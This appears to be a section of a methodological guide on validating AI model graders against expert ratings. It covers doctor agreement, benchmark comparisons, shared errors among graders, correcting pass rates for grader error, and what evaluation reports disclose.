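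The doctors need practice with the rubric too. A study protocol from Rwanda, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, has 12 general practitioners work in four panels of three. They first review 10 simulated cases to establish a common frame of reference, then score the real consultations independently. Their time is the main expense. In another Rwandan study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, senior doctors earned about $9.17 for each question-and-answer pair they evaluated. At that rate, the clinic would pay about $1,470 to have two doctors each score all 80 of its answers, and doctors earn more in most countries.

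Before looking at the grader's scores, the clinic should measure how often the doctors agree with each other, because the grader can't match both doctors when their scores differ. It should then compare the grader with each doctor, one criterion at a time.

| Criterion (invented example) | Doctors agree with each other | Grader agrees with a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the interaction | 95% | 93% |
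| States the maximum dose | 98% | 97% |
| Says when to seek care | 80% | 79% |
| Invents a fact | 92% | 74% |

The grader agrees with the doctors on "Says when to seek care" 79% of the time, about as often as the doctors agree with each other, so the clinic should revise the criterion or accept that it is a matter of opinion. The 74% agreement on "Invents a fact" is a failure of the grader itself. An average over all four criteria (86% for the grader, 91% for the doctors) would hide the difference between these two problems. The clinic should also split each figure by system. If the grader agrees with the doctors about invented facts in 82% of System A's answers but only 66% of System B's, its errors could change which system scores higher.

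In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a grader if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished statistically from the experts' agreement with each other. They designed this test as the last stage in choosing graders for an AI dental hygiene coach, and haven't carried it out yet. With a small sample, a grader can pass even if it agrees with the experts much less than they agree with each other. Suppose the experts agree with each other 90% of the time and the grader agrees with them 75% of the time. With 20 answers, the uncertainty in that 15-point gap is roughly ±23 points, so the grader passes, but with 200 answers it is about ±7 points, and the same grader fails. Evaluators would do better to decide in advance how large a shortfall they can accept, such as 5 points, and keep the grader only if the whole uncertainty interval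 for the gap is within that limit.

The clinic also needs to know how well a grader could do without reading the answers. Rao and Callison-Burch made this comparison in their study of decision models, described below. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated assistant replies, always predicting the same level for a criterion matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three language models they tested as graders matched it only 39% to 55% of the time. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68.1%, and no grader was clearly better.

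A validation result applies only to the grader, rubric and kind of answer that the clinic tested. If the supplier updates the model or the clinic edits the rubric, the clinic can reuse the doctors' existing scores for the new comparison, provided the criteria still mean the same thing. It should add some new answers each time, because a rubric repeatedly adjusted on the same sample can come to fit that sample better than it fits other answers.

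### Where graders match experts

The closest match is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a cybersecurity benchmark that gave AI agents a copy of the disk from a hacked computer and asked them to report what the attacker had done and how to repair the damage. The researchers staged the ten attacks themselves, so they knew what the agents should find. Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints, each specifying the evidence for one finding, such as a scheduled task the attacker left behind. An agent could earn up to 3 points for detecting a problem and 2 for planning the repair.

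Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) scored the reports. To check them, a security expert who hadn't seen their scores graded ten agents' work on each of 60 randomly chosen checkpoints. The expert's scores and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, of 0.94. The scores differed by 0.15 points on average, and the models were slightly stricter.

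Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The expert and the graders were within one point of each other 98% of the time, but on a scale from 0 to 2, they could differ by more than that only if one gave a 0 and the other a 2. The agents also varied greatly in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. There was only one expert, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. Even so, an average error of 0.15 points is small on these scales.

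Graders can also do well on medical work. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a grader with physicians on real conversations about surgery between patients and an AI system. Using the same four categories, the grader and physicians agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the best grader of clinical summaries reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators, using a nine-part instrument that researchers had already validated for use by people.

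A 2026 study from Rwanda in *npj Digital Medicine* had a much worse result. Its best grader matched clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria, and the graders missed demographic bias.

The difference probably depends on how much of the judgment the rubric's author has already made. Subject matter can't explain it, since graders both succeeded and failed on medical work. A *SecRespond* checkpoint names what to look for, so the grader mainly has to find it in the report. A criterion about demographic bias leaves the grader to recognise which assumptions about a patient are unfair, and no rubric can list them all.

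Rao and Callison-Burch compared human and language model scores on a set of essays by English learners. Human raters matched the rounded average of their colleagues 51.4% of the time, but the three models matched the human label only 14–30% of the time. Of the human labels, 36.3% were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's scores. Rao and Callison-Burch think the raters may have shared a convention about what deserves a top score, which the criterion texts given to the models didn't mention. They formed this explanation after looking at the errors, so it still needs to be tested. They suggest giving the models example essays for each level.

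These studies differ in their models, tasks and measures as well as their criteria, so the comparison is only suggestive. A concrete criterion doesn't guarantee correct scores either. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim had graders score 30 invented items that were clearly good or clearly bad. One HealthBench criterion fails any reply that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that a reply consisting only of such questions should fail, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving an explanation. The criterion was clear about what to look for, but it was met only when the questions were absent. Testing graders on a few obvious cases like these costs almost nothing, so the clinic should do it before paying its doctors.

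### Simple and elaborate grading methods

Validation also shows whether an elaborate grading method is worth the extra effort. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on four sets of work that experts had already scored: school essays, answers about laboratory biology, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. The simplest method gave the grader the experts' rubric in a single prompt. The others split the rubric into smaller items, had a model rewrite it, or used a program to optimise the prompt.

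The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, adjusted so that scales of different lengths are comparable. Lower is better.

| Task | Original rubric, one prompt | Smaller items | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
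| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |

With this grader, none of the elaborate methods was clearly better than the original rubric, and several of the small differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts did badly because the program tuned them on artificial examples.

Some of the results suggest that graders had failed and were giving nearly everything the same score. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had almost the same error on harmful requests, 0.436 or 0.437. With the optimised prompt, four had the same error on DNA orders, 0.188. Different models would be unlikely to make equally large mistakes if their scores depended on the work. Checking against expert scores would reveal this failure, as would counting how often the grader gave each score, which DeShong and colleagues include in an early stage of their procedure.

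The "smaller items" column seems to contradict the earlier advice that the clinic should score one criterion at a time. But for essays and harmful requests, a model had generated the smaller criteria from a general rubric. The biology answers are a fairer test because experts had written a list of up to 22 items for each question. Scoring each item in its own call reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. It raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.120 to 0.144, but that change is well within the margin of error. Separate calls may mainly help weaker graders, so the clinic should try scoring items both separately and together on the answers its doctors have scored.

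Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who weren't experts. Its error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the people did, but only three people took part in each comparison. This is some evidence for replacing untrained scorers with a model, but not for replacing doctors. Dev and colleagues urge developers to validate graders against subject experts before using them. All five models are now old, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current ones.

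### Why agreement among graders is weak evidence

Checking one model grader against another is cheaper than getting expert scores, and Google recommends it as part of an audit. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the audit's three steps: score the same output repeatedly to measure stability, compare the grader with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and use several graders. At least two models should score each output, and a change in how well they agree can reveal a problem before anyone has time for a human review.

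This can flag problems, but agreement between graders doesn't show that both are right. In Han and Kim's experiment, rewriting the most disputed clauses brought the graders closer together on news summaries but changed their agreement with expert ratings by −0.007 on Kendall's tau, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the same number of other clauses. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that agreeing more with each other brought the graders closer to people.

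The likely reason is that an unclear clause has several possible meanings, and the graders' disagreement doesn't show which one the experts had in mind. If one grader thinks "relevant" means "about the main event" and another thinks it means "useful to the reader", an editor can make them agree by choosing either meaning. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement among graders to find unclear clauses, and using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

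Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether decision models, a very different kind of grader, would make different mistakes. A decision model reads the output and a criterion, then returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing an explanation. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 human-scored judgments from seven benchmarks.

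The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and far cheaper. Jev's main run cost $0.063 in total, while the language models' runs cost 29 to 325 times as much. But on all seven sets of work with graded levels, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, the average kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 among Jev and the language models and 0.31 between them and the labels.

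Rao and Callison-Burch also took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven sets and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same 84 judgments. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is inevitable, since two harsh graders will often give the same low score. To allow for this, they calculated how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other work with the same criterion and the same correct label, and arrived at an expected rate of 50.3%. For the Decider, the observed and expected rates were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often, at 94.8%.

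Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes. Where several people had scored the work, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where those people disagreed, so the graders' scores may have matched a reasonable minority view. Disagreement can't explain the repeated errors on the other ten, where the human raters were unanimous. Shared training data is another possible cause. A close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna labeled some of the Decider's training examples, and nobody outside the companies knows what data the other models were trained on.

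### Panels, cascades and human disagreements

Shared errors limit how accurate a panel of graders can be. Suppose three graders each give the right yes/no verdict on 80% of answers, and the clinic takes the majority verdict.

| Invented example | Two graders agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 68% | 90% |
| Half of each grader's errors are common to all three | 82% | 87% |
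| All errors are common to all three | 100% | 80% |

The graders are equally accurate in every row. As they share more errors, they agree more, and using three of them improves accuracy less. In the second row, all three are wrong on the same 10% of answers, so even a panel of 100 such graders couldn't be right more than 90% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that no panel that took the median verdict was clearly more accurate than its best member. A panel can still help by averaging out differences in severity, and including graders from different model families can reduce self-preference. Wang and colleagues found that the three *SecRespond* graders differed mainly in strictness and that none noticeably favoured its own family, although they came from three of the companies whose models they were scoring.

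A panel can look better than it is if it leaves out difficult cases. On Han and Kim's news summaries, the majority score of five graders had a tau of 0.550 with expert ratings, compared with 0.501 for the graders' average score. But a majority score existed only when at least three graders gave the same number, so the 0.550 covers 974 of the 1,280 scores, while the 0.501 covers all of them.

A cheaper alternative is a cascade, in which a fast grader scores everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades could match the best language model for less than half its cost on most sets of work. With Jev first and the three original language models as the second stage, no cascade was more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for uncertainty.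 The cascade keeps the first grader's confident verdicts, which were the most likely to contain errors that the second grader would also have made.

The same problem arises if the clinic sends its doctors only the answers on which the graders disagree. That is an efficient way to find unclear criteria, but the doctors will never see the errors that every grader makes. The doctors should also review a random sample of the answers on which all graders agreed confidently.

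The doctors will disagree too, so the clinic has to combine their verdicts into a standard for the grader. The usual choices are to take the average, take the majority or have a third expert decide, and each can affect the result. For the essays by English learners, the label was the raters' average rounded to a whole level, and 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, which made the Decider seem 0.46 levels too harsh. If they had rounded them down, the same scores would have shown almost no bias.

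Leaving out disputed cases makes the grader look better, since those are usually the hardest. Han and Kim compared their graders with the majority of physicians on HealthBench and excluded ties, which left about 650 of 799 cases. Excluding ties is reasonable if the report says how many cases were left out. The clinic can keep each doctor's original verdict, have a third doctor settle the disputes, and publish the grader's agreement with and without the disputed cases. If the third doctor thinks both verdicts are acceptable, the grader shouldn't lose credit for either.

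### Correcting a pass rate

If validation shows that a grader makes predictable mistakes, the clinic can correct for them. Suppose it later has both systems answer 1,000 patient questions, and the grader passes 78% of System A's answers and 82% of System B's. The correction needs two figures, which the clinic estimates from answers that the doctors have also judged:

- Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, where "good" means that the doctors pass them.
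- Specificity is the share of bad answers that the grader fails.

The grader's passes include good answers that it judged correctly and bad ones that it missed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Rearranging this gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For System A, it gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.65, or 73.8%.

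| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 78% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Corrected pass rate | 73.8% | 71.1% |

System B led by 4 points, but after correction System A leads by 2.7. The grader misses half of System B's bad answers but only 30% of System A's, perhaps because System B's invented facts are worded more confidently.

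The correction works only if the clinic estimates the grader's errors separately for each system. If it combined the two samples and used a specificity of 0.60 for both, the corrected rates would be 69.1% for System A and 76.4% for System B. Applying the same correction to both systems can't reverse their order if the grader is better than chance, and here it would widen System B's misleading lead.

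The formula can also give impossible results. If the observed pass rate is higher than the sensitivity, the corrected rate is over 100%, so at least one of the estimates is inaccurate or doesn't apply to these answers. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. Such a grader passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate doesn't measure their quality.

### The uncertainty that the correction adds

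Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, often from few answers. Suppose the doctors judge 140 randomly chosen answers from each system, passing 100 and failing 40. The grader passes 95 of the 100 good answers from either system. It fails 28 of System A's 40 bad answers and 20 of System B's. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/g + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

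Here p is the observed pass rate, t is the corrected pass rate, N is the number of answers the grader scored, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad answers in the doctors' sample.

The standard error is 4.3 points for System A and 6.7 for System B, so System A's lead of 2.7 points has a 95% interval from about −13 to 18. Before the correction, System B looked clearly better, with a 4-point lead and an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. The clinic can't conclude that System A is better, but System B's lead isn't reliable either. Even the difference in specificity could be due to chance, since it was estimated from only 40 bad answers from each system.

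More expert scores would reduce the uncertainty in the lead only up to a point. Even if the clinic knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the uncertainty would still be about ±6.6 points with 1,000 answers per system. Dividing by 0.65 or 0.45 magnifies the sampling error in the observed rates, so correcting the scores of a grader with low specificity takes more answers to reach the same precision.

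The formula also ignores useful information. When the doctors' sample comes at random from the same 1,000 answers, it contains direct evidence of how many are good. The clinic can use this by asking how often the doctors agree with each of the grader's verdicts:

true pass rate = observed rate × (share of the grader's passes that are good) + (1 − observed rate) × (share of its fails that are good)

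In System A's sample, the grader passed 107 answers, of which 95 were good, and failed 33, of which 5 were good. The result is 0.78 × 95/107 + 0.22 × 5/33, or 72.6%. For System B it is 0.82 × 95/115 + 0.18 × 5/25, or 71.3%. System A now leads by 1.2 points, give or take 8.7. The conclusion is the same, but the interval is just over half as wide.

The second method also suits the sampling recommended at the start of this section. If the clinic shows its doctors extra answers with low scores, the grader's fails will be overrepresented in the sample, and sensitivity and specificity calculated directly from it will be wrong. The second method still works if the clinic picks answers at random within the passes and within the fails. If it samples from several score ranges, it can estimate the share of good answers in each range and weight each share by the total number of answers in that range.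 The first formula is more useful when the doctors' scores come from an earlier batch with a different pass rate, as long as the grader's error rates are likely to carry over.

For scores from 1 to 10, the clinic can subtract the average gap between the grader's scores and the doctors' scores from the grader's scores, again separately for each system. None of these corrections removes errors that the doctors and the grader both make.

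### What to disclose

A reader who sees only "System A scored 7.6 and System B 7.2" can't judge any of this. The clinic's report should include:

- the full rubric, with its version number, levels, weights and examples, and the complete prompt for a model grader;
- the grader's exact version, its settings, the dates of the runs and any known relationship to the systems (Rao and Callison-Burch warn that later requests under the same model name may return different verdicts);
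- what the scorers could see, and how often they guessed which system had written an answer;
- how the clinic chose the answers for expert scoring, how many came from each system, and who the experts were;
- the experts' agreement with each other and the grader's agreement with them, by criterion and by system, with the numbers of answers as well as percentages;
- how the clinic settled disagreements, and how many disputed cases it left out;
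- the original and corrected results, both with intervals;
- missing, refused or cut-off outputs, and any change to the plan after scoring began.

Missing outputs can affect a ranking. In *SecRespond*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten attacks, so its average covers only the other nine. If that attack was harder than the rest, the refusal improves the model's average. Wang and colleagues report the gap below their results, so readers can recalculate the other models' averages without that attack. DeShong and colleagues report that one of the two coaching models they compared may have lost partly because some of its answers were cut off. Han and Kim provide a table for changes of plan, with the date of each change, the reason and whether scoring had started.

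Sometimes an evaluator has a good reason to withhold some of this information. Dev and colleagues did not publish their two biology rubrics because they contain sensitive material. They still described how the experts scored the work, how many items there were and how far each grader's scores were from the experts', so a reader can judge the graders without seeing the questions.
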